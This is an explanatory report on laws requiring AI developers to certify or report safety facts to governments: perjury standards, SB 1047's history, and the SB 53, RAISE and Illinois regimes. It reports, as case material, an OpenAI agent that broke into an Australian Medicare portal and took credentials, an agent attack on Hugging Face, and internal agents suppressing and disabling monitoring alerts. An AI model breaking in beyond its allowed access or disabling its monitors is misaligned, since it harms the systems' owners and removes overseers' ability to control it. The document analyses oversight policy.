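# Mandatory certification of safety facts by AI developers to state bodies

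## What it means to certify a safety fact to the state

Under mandatory certification, the law requires a company to sign a statement to a public authority that certain facts are true, and sets a penalty if they are false. Lawyers also call this attestation. Safety facts are checkable facts about what an AI developer does internally, such as whether it ran a test, what the result was, whether an incident took place, or whether a safeguard was in force on a given day. Proposals to require such certification target frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the largest and most capable AI models. California, New York and Illinois already require these companies to publish or file safety documents, though not under oath, and legislators elsewhere are deciding how much further to go.

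On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent at OpenAI broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, in this case with access to the web. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the company's account. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model for internal use only, without the full safeguards of its public products, and had asked it to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures, found a way into the non-public part of the service, ran commands there, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached anyone's medical records. Anews' *OpenAI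 apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that, according to Australian officials, the portal is separate from the systems that handle individual claims.

OpenAI learned of the breach in August, after it began reviewing earlier training runs. The review followed a July attack by its agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline of emails and texts that a minister later tabled in parliament, shows that OpenAI's security team had written up the Medicare incident by 12 August. The team told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September by emailing an address for public tip-offs. Agency staff found the message about 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox, and the Prime Minister's office heard nine days after OpenAI had sent it. The Straits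 Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reported that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both acknowledged to a parliamentary inquiry that notification had been at their own discretion.

Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI was unaware for up to 54 and aware but silent for at least 29. A duty to report would have shortened the silence. New York's law sets a limit of 72 hours, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington research institute. That limit, starting on 12 August, would have brought the news to Australia by 15 August. It would not have shortened the period before OpenAI knew, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. A duty to certify might have shortened that period. If OpenAI had had to sign a statement at the end of each month that it had searched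 its training logs for break-ins and reported all it found, somebody would have had to search before signing. It is uncertain whether they would have found this breach, because the review that did find it spanned "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and OpenAI undertook it only because of Hugging Face.

### Five instruments

Reporting and certifying are two of the five ways a state can learn about or control what happens inside an AI developer. The others are publication, third-party audit, and licensing.

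Publication is the most common method. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and commitments, including six American state bills and the European Union's code of practice, and found that all of them contain a duty or promise to publish a safety framework, often in redacted form. A safety framework is the developer's written plan for assessing and reducing the worst risks of its models. Publication lets researchers, journalists and competitors check the company's conduct against its promises, without the state having to employ them. But the company chooses the wording and, when something unforeseen happens, often the timing. OpenAI discussed a separate episode, which it called the "wiki incident", only after Reuters had written about it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company then conceded that the industry had no clear standard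 for reporting misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that nobody intended.

A company can report facts to an agency that it would be foolish to publish. Services Australia, for example, needed to hear about the security flaw in its server before the public did. A reporting law also sets a deadline, which companies find hard to set for themselves. When Singapore asked AI firms in October to share details of incidents immediately, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, promised to alert those affected once the company was confident that something had happened, but did not commit to a timeline. He said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* that some governments want a deep analysis first and others want to know at once. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, had told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had been trying to come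 up with a standard for itself, and that setting one was "a function that a legal measure can provide".

Certification makes a named person answerable to the state for a specific claim. Without it, a security team can send a vaguely worded report from a shared address, and no individual is responsible for what it says. A signer who faces a penalty for a false claim has a personal reason to check it before signing. Certification also leaves a dated claim on file that a prosecutor or a former employee can later compare with the facts. It does not give the state an independent check, because everything in the certificate still comes from the developer.

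An audit adds a second reviewer, who can catch an error that the developer honestly missed. American legislators have not agreed on whether to require one. According to CSIS, the California and New York bills each required an audit at some stage but lost that requirement before signature, while Illinois kept it. Under a looser federal arrangement, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office of the Commerce Department, tests models from five leading companies before release. The Next Web counted more than 40 such evaluations by the office, which has fewer than 200 staff and cannot compel disclosure or block a release. The publication also judged that the companies will always know more about their models than the evaluators do, which limits any audit whose scope the developer controls.

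Only a licence lets the state refuse permission in advance. OpenAI itself called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, but the most burdensome approaches have since failed in the American states. A licensing body would still need evidence for its decisions, and would most likely ask for reports, certificates and audits.

Governments can combine these. In November 2026, Australia responded to the Medicare breach by announcing a new safety regulator with power to penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or do not "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* adds that companies would also have to report misaligned behaviour. The government plans to put the bill to parliament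 in 2027.

### Six elements of a certification

An officer of an AI company might have to sign a hypothetical statement like this: "We ran every test our framework requires before release." Whether that signature is worth anything depends on six elements: the statement, the signer, the knowledge standard, the recipient, the penalty and the means of checking.

The statement comes first because a badly worded one can be true but useless. "Every test" can be checked if the framework lists its tests by name, but it means little if the framework promises only "appropriate evaluations". A test still counts as run if the model failed it. "Before release" leaves out any model that a company uses only internally. The Medicare agent ran on such a model, so the statement could have been true of every product OpenAI sold that summer and still had no bearing on the breach.

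Choosing who should sign is difficult because the engineer who ran the tests knows what happened but has no authority over the company, while the chief executive knows mostly what others report. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September and did not mention the breach. Kwon told the inquiry that Altman had not known of it then, although others in the company had. If Altman had signed a statement that day that he personally knew of no incident involving Australia, it would have been true by Kwon's account but would still have misled the Australian government. A law can address this by requiring the officer to sign for what the company knows, or to declare that he has asked the people who would know.

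The knowledge standard sets what a signer must have known or believed before the law punishes a false statement. Legislators can punish only deliberate lies, or also cover recklessness, or also cover failure to make reasonable inquiries, or punish any false statement whatever its cause. Each stricter standard gives signers more reason to check their statements, but also more reason to hedge them until they can hardly be false.

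The recipient matters partly because someone there has to read the certificate. OpenAI's email reached an inbox that staff checked once a day, and five days passed before the agency confirmed the vulnerability. An office that receives certificates from AI developers would need staff who can tell a thorough test from a token one. The recipient also determines which criminal law applies, since false statements to a federal agency, a state agency and a foreign government fall under different statutes.

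The penalty can fall on the company or on an individual officer. A large developer can absorb a fine, and its shareholders bear the loss, but an officer sentenced to prison must serve the sentence personally.

Last, the state needs a way to check what developers certify, such as access to logs, inspections, auditors or employees who are free to talk. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. If the state can't find out for itself, a developer that certifies falsely risks a penalty only if the truth leaks.

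### Perjury and false statements

The two relevant offences in American federal law are perjury and making a false statement. Perjury, under section 1621 of Title 18 of the United States Code, means willfully stating under oath, on a point that matters, something one does not believe to be true. Section 1746 of Title 28 generally allows a written declaration, dated and signed "under penalty of perjury", to replace a sworn one in federal matters, so the signer need not appear before a notary. The false-statement offence, under section 1001 of Title 18, requires no oath. A person commits it by knowingly and willfully making a materially false statement in a matter within the jurisdiction of the federal government, or by concealing a material fact through a trick or scheme. A falsehood is material if it was capable of influencing an official decision. Either crime normally carries up to five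 years in prison.

An oath adds less to a federal filing than to a state one. A person who knowingly lies to a federal agency on a material point already risks prison under section 1001, even without an oath, though the oath does make it hard for a signer to claim later that he took the form for routine paperwork. Section 1001 does not generally cover statements to state agencies, but a lie told to one under oath can violate the state's own perjury law.

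Neither offence creates a duty to speak. If OpenAI had been silent for four weeks toward an American agency instead of an Australian one, the silence would not by itself have been a false statement, unless some other law required the company to report. A certification statute both requires the company to speak and penalises lying.

An honest mistake is neither crime, because perjury depends on what the signer believed and the false-statement offence on what he knew. Suppose the invented sentence is false because one test crashed halfway and the company's dashboard marked it complete. An officer who relied on the dashboard and signed in good faith has committed neither crime, however bad the consequences, but one who had seen the crash log has lied. The case is harder if the officer heard there was trouble with the test and deliberately avoided asking about it. Courts often allow a jury to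 treat deliberate avoidance of a fact as knowledge of it, but carelessness is not enough.

Two statements from OpenAI's dealings with Australia show how hard this line is to apply from outside. In the email of 10 September, OpenAI's security team wrote that its review had "found no evidence" that the model accessed credentials. But *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the apology OpenAI published on 28 September, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved, as IT-Online and Anews report. Both statements could be honest, because the review may have gone further in the eighteen days between them, or the writers may have meant different things by "credentials". The other statement is Kwon's reply to an MP who asked whether staff had used AI to write the email. He said he did not think so but would check. Days later Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, relaying Guardian Australia,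 reported that OpenAI's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the email and that people had checked the final text. If that report is right, Kwon's answer was wrong but not a lie.

The email's wording is also a problem because "Our review found no evidence" describes only the review, and it can be true even when what the reader cares about is false. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer had asked a film producer, who was under oath, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. The producer answered truthfully that his company had once had one, but did not mention his own. The Supreme Court held that a literally true answer is not perjury even if it misleads, and that the questioner is responsible for pressing for a direct answer. A legislature that drafts a certificate is in the questioner's position but cannot ask follow-up questions.

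### For and against compulsion

The argument for compelling such statements is that only the developer knows the relevant facts. The evidence of the Medicare breach was in OpenAI's own logs and concerned a model the public had never seen, and the breached agency had noticed nothing. One objection is cost. By Information Age's account, OpenAI said in the week before the inquiry's hearing that it was spending more than US$500,000 a day, with some 7,000 dedicated processors, to search about 50 petabytes of data for incidents. Not every frontier developer could afford a search like that to make sure a statement was true before signing it. Another objection is that certification could make developers more cautious about disclosure. Kwon explained the delay by saying that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking, and a penalty for false statements gives its lawyers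 one more reason to wait and to write vaguely. Finally, officials who receive true certificates may come to believe that the models are safe, when they only have proof that certain procedures took place.

The worry that certification will make signers too cautious is strongest where speed matters. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports Kwon's lesson that it is better to inform "even with partial information", but a careful person will not sign partial information under penalty of perjury. A quick unsworn notice, followed by a signed account once the facts have settled, would address most of this worry. It would not address false comfort, which depends on the wording that legislators ask people to certify.

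## California's SB 1047 and the penalty of perjury

California's Senate Bill 1047 was meant to prevent catastrophes from the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024, the legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. For most of that time, the bill would have made lying in certain filings about AI safety perjury, a felony in California. The Senate extended that penalty from one document to three in April. Wiener removed it in August, after opponents claimed it would send software developers to prison for honest mistakes.

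### What a developer had to determine and sign

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and others of similar capability. Wiener's original text, the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required developers to consider before training such a model whether it might have a "hazardous capability", meaning an ability to make certain disasters significantly easier to cause. The disasters listed were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, the same amount of damage from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human, and other threats of comparable severity. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts modified the model to bring it out.

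If the developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had such a capability or might come close to one, it could make what the bill called a positive safety determination. Since the model did not exist yet, the bill let the developer clear it by comparison, if it would score lower on every relevant benchmark than either a smaller model that plainly had no hazardous capabilities or a large model that had already been through the process. This suited a company repeating what others had done, but a company building the strongest model yet could hardly use it.

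The bill would have required a developer that made the determination to send a certificate, under penalty of perjury, to the Frontier Model Division, an office the bill would have created inside the state's Department of Technology. The certificate had to give the basis for the determination. A developer that submitted one would have been exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

A developer that could not make a positive determination for its model could still train it, subject to nine duties. These included protecting the model against theft, being able to shut it down completely, and writing and following a safety protocol that specified the tests and results needed to rule out a hazardous capability. The developer could not start training if an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. It had to test the model after training. If the results supported a positive determination, it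 had to file a certificate of compliance with its test methods and results no later than 30 days after release. If they did not, it had to put safeguards in place before release and certify its compliance every year. The chief technology officer or someone more senior had to sign the annual certificate, which described the model's hazardous capabilities and assessed the risk that the protocol would fail to contain them.

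In the February text, only the certificate filed before training carried the penalty of perjury. This is easy to miss because the official summary at the head of the bill mentions perjury immediately after the annual certificate. The text did not specify who had to sign the pre-training certificate, although it required a senior officer to sign the unsworn annual one.

### If the determination was wrong

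A developer lost its lighter treatment if its determination was unreasonable, meaning that it reached the wrong answer because it overlooked foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its testing. A risk was foreseeable if a body such as the US AI Safety Institute, or any developer of a comparable model, had identified it by the time of release. The text did not require the other developer to have published its finding, so under a literal reading a company could have been unreasonable for missing a risk that only a competitor knew about.

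Such a developer would have breached every duty it had skipped. The Attorney General could have asked a court for a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for any later one. For a model that had cost $200 million excluding labour, the maximum for a first violation would have been $20 million. In response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the court could also have ordered the developer to delete the model. This liability was civil and, unlike a perjury conviction, could have applied to a company whose staff had been honest throughout.

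An amendment of 20 March softened the bill's civil provisions. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis written for a hearing on 2 April, a developer that had made a good-faith error stayed in compliance if it reported the error to the Division within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the full set of duties. The California Legislature's text of 8 April kept that deadline, which ran from the end of training rather than from the discovery of the error. A developer that learned of its mistake from a customer six months after release therefore could not use the clause, and would have had to argue that its determination had been reasonable when it made it.

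### From one oath to three

The Senate rewrote the scheme on 16 April, in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The positive safety determination became a "limited duty exemption", which developers could seek but no longer had to consider. An honest error no longer made an exemption unreasonable if the developer reported the error in time. But the Senate also extended the penalty of perjury to the two certificates that had lacked it, the one filed after testing and the annual one.

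Before this change, a developer could avoid signing anything under oath by accepting the nine duties. Afterwards, the bill required a sworn statement from every developer of a covered model. A company that claimed the exemption had to swear to its reasons, and any other company had to have its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, swear every year that it had complied.

Much of what that officer had to swear to was ordinary fact, such as whether the company had sent its protocol to the Division, which tests it had run and how the model had done. Some of it was judgement, because he also had to certify compliance with a section that required security measures "appropriate in light of the risks", forbade release while an "unreasonable risk" remained and, from April, demanded any other measures that were "reasonably necessary". An officer could honestly believe that his company had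 met these requirements, but he could not confirm it just by checking records.

The April text also made a false certificate somewhat easier to catch. Developers had to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting false or materially misleading statements about the safety protocol, and employees could also report suspected violations to the Attorney General. The Division was to review the annual certificates and publish summaries of its findings.

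By 5 June the bill was in the California State Assembly. The text of that date required a developer to "provide reasonable assurance" that its model had no hazardous capability, rather than to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of one. It defined reasonable assurance as something less than "full certainty or practical certainty". All three certificates were still made under penalty of perjury, and the developer now had to file the post-training certificate whether or not the tests had earned an exemption.

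The exemption disappeared two weeks later. According to the California Assembly's *SB 1047*, an analysis by its privacy committee, the committee proposed to eliminate the exemption, put the Division under a new Board of Frontier Models, and require third-party audits from 2028. LegiScan's *Bill Texts*, a list of the bill's versions, dates the next version to 20 June. From then on, the bill gave every covered developer the same duties, with no reduction for swearing that a model was harmless, and required each to certify, still under penalty of perjury, that it had complied.

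### Did developers have to swear to the future?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected within two weeks of the bill's introduction. ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* argued that developers would have to predict the performance of a model they had not yet trained, and certify the prediction "under the specter of perjury". Researchers who favoured regulating frontier models had also written that new capabilities were very hard to foresee. ITIF also suggested that if someone later used the model to cause harm its developer could not have predicted, the Division could "seemingly hold them liable for a felony".

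ITIF was right that the February text called for a prediction. A developer could clear a model before training if it "will have lower performance" than the model it was compared with, and nobody can know that for certain in advance. But the developer certified the basis for its conclusion. Suppose a company certifies a forecast that its model will score below an older one on every biology benchmark, and the finished model scores above it. The certificate is still true if the company really made that forecast and relied on it. It is false if the company's own researchers had forecast the opposite in a memo the signer had read. Misuse by a stranger two years later would not affect whether the certificate was true. The Division also could not have held anyone liable for a felony, because it could only review certificates, issue guidance and advise the Attorney General.

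Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups, later put the objection more bluntly, promoting the idea that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains that perjury in California, like the federal offence, requires a deliberate lie. Wiener made the same point in a letter to Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz: "Good faith mistakes are not perjury". He added that harms caused by a model and wrong predictions about its performance were not perjury either.

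Wiener's answer is correct but slightly too reassuring, because section 125 of California's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something one does not know to be true the same as a statement one knows to be false. A signer who believed the statement still has a defence, but one who had no idea whether it was correct may not. A chief technology officer who wrote "this model has no hazardous capability" without having looked at the tests would have taken a real risk. He would have been safe writing "we ran these eleven tests, with these results, and conclude from them that it has none", as long as the tests and results were as he described. The bill called for the basis of the determination, which already encouraged the safer kind of statement.

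The critics' best case was against the annual certificate, though they put it badly. From 16 April the bill required an officer to swear to compliance with open-ended duties, which he could not fully verify, and section 125 applies to exactly that kind of statement. He could have protected himself by asking his staff and recording their answers, or by hedging the certificate so heavily that the Division learned very little from it.

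Some opponents also claimed, wrongly, that developers would have to "prove" or "guarantee" that no use of their model could cause a catastrophe. Even the February text set the standard only at what a developer could reasonably exclude, and the June text explicitly ruled out the stricter reading. According to Brookings, this misreading probably helped get the "reasonable assurance" standard removed.

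Brookings also reports a more sober worry, that an ambitious prosecutor could misuse the perjury clause. Even a failed charge can badly harm the person who faces it. But prosecutors rarely bring perjury cases and win even fewer, because intent is so difficult to prove. To prove that an officer had lied about their belief about a future model, a prosecutor would probably have needed internal messages that contradicted the certificate. The clause was therefore much less of a threat to honest signers than its critics claimed, though dishonest signers probably also had less to fear from it than its supporters hoped.

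### The August amendments

On 15 August an Assembly committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 3, subject to amendments that appeared in the text four days later, according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy. The amendments removed the penalty of perjury, and the bill created no new criminal liability, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Nathan Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The overview adds that the certificate of compliance became a "statement of compliance", subject to existing law on submitting false documents to a public agency. Brookings describes that law as California's standard civil liability for lying to the government. Wiener maintained that opponents had misrepresented the perjury clause, but said a civil penalty would deter lies well enough.

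TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* credits the AI developer Anthropic with some of the August changes. Brookings traces one of them, a limit on lawsuits, to the company's request. The Attorney General could now sue only once a critical harm had happened or was imminent, not over careless safety practices before then. Calvin describes a matching limit on civil penalties, which would apply only to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. If a developer had filed a false statement and a former employee had exposed it before anyone was hurt, the state could not have imposed the bill's large penalties and would have had to rely on the general law about false documents. These limits may have weakened the certificate more than the loss of the oath did. Brookings calls the limit on lawsuits the most significant amendment to the bill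 and doubts that removing perjury would have changed much, since convictions are so rare.

The amendments also removed the proposed Frontier Model Division and made the Attorney General the recipient of the statements. Three of the Division's jobs went to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency: updating the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance, and writing binding rules for auditors. The Board of Frontier Models remained, with nine members instead of five, to oversee that work. The Attorney General could act directly on a false statement, whereas the Division could only have given advice. But the Division would have been a specialist office required to review every annual certificate, and its fees would have paid for the work.

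Other checks partly made up for the loss. The final bill required an outside auditor to examine each developer's compliance every year, which no version before June had guaranteed. Developers would have had to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions, and show the Attorney General the full versions on request. An auditor who knowingly made a material misrepresentation in a report would have faced a civil penalty.

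### The veto

The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate agreed the next day by 30 to 9. Newsom received it on 9 September and vetoed it on 29 September.

In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected to the bill's choice of which models to cover. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive ones could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it would apply strict standards even to a large model's basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do and how they are developing.

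Newsom did not mention certification, perjury or the statement of compliance. The oath had been out of the bill for six weeks by then, so his silence is weak evidence of what he thought of the oath. He did agree that developers should adopt safety protocols and that "severe consequences" for bad actors should be "clear and enforceable". In 2025 he signed Wiener's narrower successor bill, SB 53, which has no oath either.

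## Filing without an oath in California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, requires large AI developers to publish safety documents and to send some information to the state in confidence. It has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final, heavily amended one in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require an annual independent audit of large AI developers.

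The heaviest duties in all three states fall on "large" frontier developers. In California and New York, these are companies that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

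| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
| What developers file | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports; a disclosure statement on identity and ownership | Incident reports; a state disclosure |
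| With whom | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Incidents: the state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| How often | Summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days | Summaries every three months or on another agreed schedule; incidents within 72 hours; disclosure statement at least every two years | Incidents within 72 hours; audit every year |
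| Who signs | No named officer, no oath | No named officer, no oath | No oath; an outside auditor checks compliance |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day over the disclosure statement | Civil penalties, with a separate limit for repeat violations |
| Confidentiality | Summaries and incident reports exempt from the public records law | Summaries and incident reports exempt from the public records law | Auditors must respect the developer's confidentiality requirements |

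### Summaries of internal use

Much of what the public learns under these laws depends on a developer releasing a model. In New York, a developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, which means making it available to outsiders. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that California requires an identical report. These reports would not have covered the internal model behind the Medicare breach.

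The confidential summaries are meant to fill this gap. SB 53 requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its models internally, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) quotes the law, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. New York copied the duty, but its office must agree to any other schedule. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, guidance from the Department of Financial Services requires developers to file within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, so a summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April.

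This duty is weak because it requires a developer to summarise "any" assessments it made, and the developer's own framework largely determines how many it makes. The framework must describe how the company assesses internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight, but neither state sets a minimum number of tests. A company whose framework commits it to one assessment a year could have little to report in the other three quarters. The state also receives only a summary, though New York's office may require further reports by rule.

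Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) reports that California exempts the summaries and incident reports from its public records law, and will publish only anonymised annual overviews, starting in 2027. New York's office must limit access to authorised staff, although it may share documents with other agencies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. Outsiders therefore can't compare what a company tells the state with what it tells everyone else. SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Medicare and Hugging Face, but the public can't look up what OpenAI had told California about the risks of using such agents internally.

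### Which incidents count

California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe one has, so continuing to investigate doesn't extend the deadline. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the company to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours, and in New York it must still file the regular report with the state, as Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) explains. The Illinois bill also set a 72-hour deadline when it passed the legislature, according to Particle News.

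New York's short report gives the event's date, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description of it, and whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to. This quick, unsworn notice suits an emergency, but the state has no guarantee of a fuller account once more is known.

The larger limitation is the list of events that trigger a report. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amended act, lists four:

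- access to, tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

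The 72-hour deadline would probably not have applied to the Medicare breach even if it had happened in New York in 2027, because nobody was hurt and OpenAI has not described the agent as deceiving the company. The Hugging Face attack similarly fell outside California's disclosure and enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

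New York's earlier list of incidents, as National Law Review summarises it, included unauthorised use of a model and critical failures of "technical or administrative controls". A testing environment that fails to keep its agents in fits more easily under control failures than under any of the four headings in the new list. Hochul had objected that the original bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new list is more specific, but the events it covers are much rarer than the ones that alarmed governments in 2026.

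The deception category might matter more in practice. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Such an event could qualify if the agents did this deceptively and the episode showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The developer first decides whether the event qualifies, and if it decides not, the state may never learn of it. New York also lets members of the public file reports, so an employee who disagrees with the developer can file one.

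### The ban on false statements

SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain nearly the same prohibition. In New York's wording, a frontier developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk its models pose or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make one about its "implementation of, or compliance with," its framework. The ban isn't limited to documents filed with the state, so it seems to cover blog posts and interviews too.

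Since *Bronston*, a literally true answer under oath is not perjury however much it misleads, but the California, New York and Illinois laws expressly cover misleading statements. Suppose a developer announces that its safety team "found no evidence" of a model evading oversight, when the team had searched only a small fraction of the logs and knew readers would assume it had searched them all. A perjury charge would probably fail even if the statement were sworn, but a civil claim under SB 53 could succeed if the omission was material and the statement concerned catastrophic risk.

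Both laws make an exception for a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". An executive who says that no model has escaped control probably meets both conditions if the monitoring team searched and told him so. If he sincerely believes it but never asked whether anyone had searched, he meets only the first, and his company could be penalized for a claim that would not make him guilty of perjury.

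California's legislature added the exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million before it passed SB 53. Both changes weakened the bill, and the second probably matters more. For the smallest developer that counts as large, with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. New York made a similar cut. According to JD Supra, the earlier version of the RAISE Act set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the present limits.

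In New York, however, the amendment also made the knowledge standard stricter. The earlier text prohibited only "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents under the act, so a prosecutor would have had to show what the company knew. Under the amended text, a false statement is a violation even if the company did not know it was false, unless the statement was both honest and reasonable. In exchange, the legislature dropped the express ban on omissions, although a half-truth can still be misleading.

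New York's act bars all frontier developers from making false statements about catastrophic risk, but the Attorney General can seek its million-dollar penalties only from large ones. A start-up with $400 million in revenue and a model above the computing threshold could lie about its catastrophic risks without facing those penalties, though other laws against deception would still apply. The act also gives private parties no right to sue over a violation.

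### New York's disclosure statement

New York added a filing requirement that California lacks. From January, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the office's costs. This resembles a licence, but the act does not require a company to pass a safety test before filing.

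The statement gives the company's business names and addresses, three contacts and its main owners. A private company must name everyone who has held at least 5 percent of it at any time in the past five years, while a publicly traded company names only holders of at least 50 percent. The company renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the information materially changes or ownership of the model changes.

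After notice and a hearing, a company can be penalized $1,000 for each day it fails to correct false information in the statement. The penalty for operating without a statement is the same, which comes to $365,000 for a full year. The good-faith exception does not apply to the statement, so a company has less protection for an honest mistake about a shareholder than for one about a biological weapons test, but the daily penalty is small. The Attorney General might also be able to treat a false statement as a failure to file a compliant document, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million. A state spokesperson declined to say how New York would act against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

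The statement could become more important, because the office prescribes its form and the company must supply "all the information required by the office". Another clause lets the office consider further reporting requirements by rule, and mentions information about what happened after an incident. The office might therefore ask each developer to declare whether it ran every test in its framework. A developer could object that the legislature meant the registration form to cover only registration details, but the rulemaking clause would support the state's reply. So far the department seems to have relied on guidance rather than regulations, and the guidance does not appear to add safety facts to the form.

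If the department added safety questions to its disclosure form, false answers might carry a criminal penalty even without an oath. Section 210.45 of New York's Penal Law makes it a misdemeanour to knowingly make a false statement in a document that bears a legally authorised notice that false statements are punishable. A form with a safety question and that notice would come close to the certificates in SB 1047. The department would first need legal authority for the notice, and would have to decide who at the company answers the question. Its portal currently requires users only to confirm that they are authorised to act for the developer.

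New York has begun hiring staff to review what developers file. The office, called DIGIT, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that its first full-time employee was Marc Gilman, whom Governor Hochul appointed in September as deputy director for the RAISE Act. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks. Attorney General Letitia James also set up a unit on 17 November to lead enforcement of the act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

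### A skipped test

Suppose a large developer commits in its framework to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The team runs late and skips the test for one model. The company releases the model anyway and states in its transparency report that it followed the framework.

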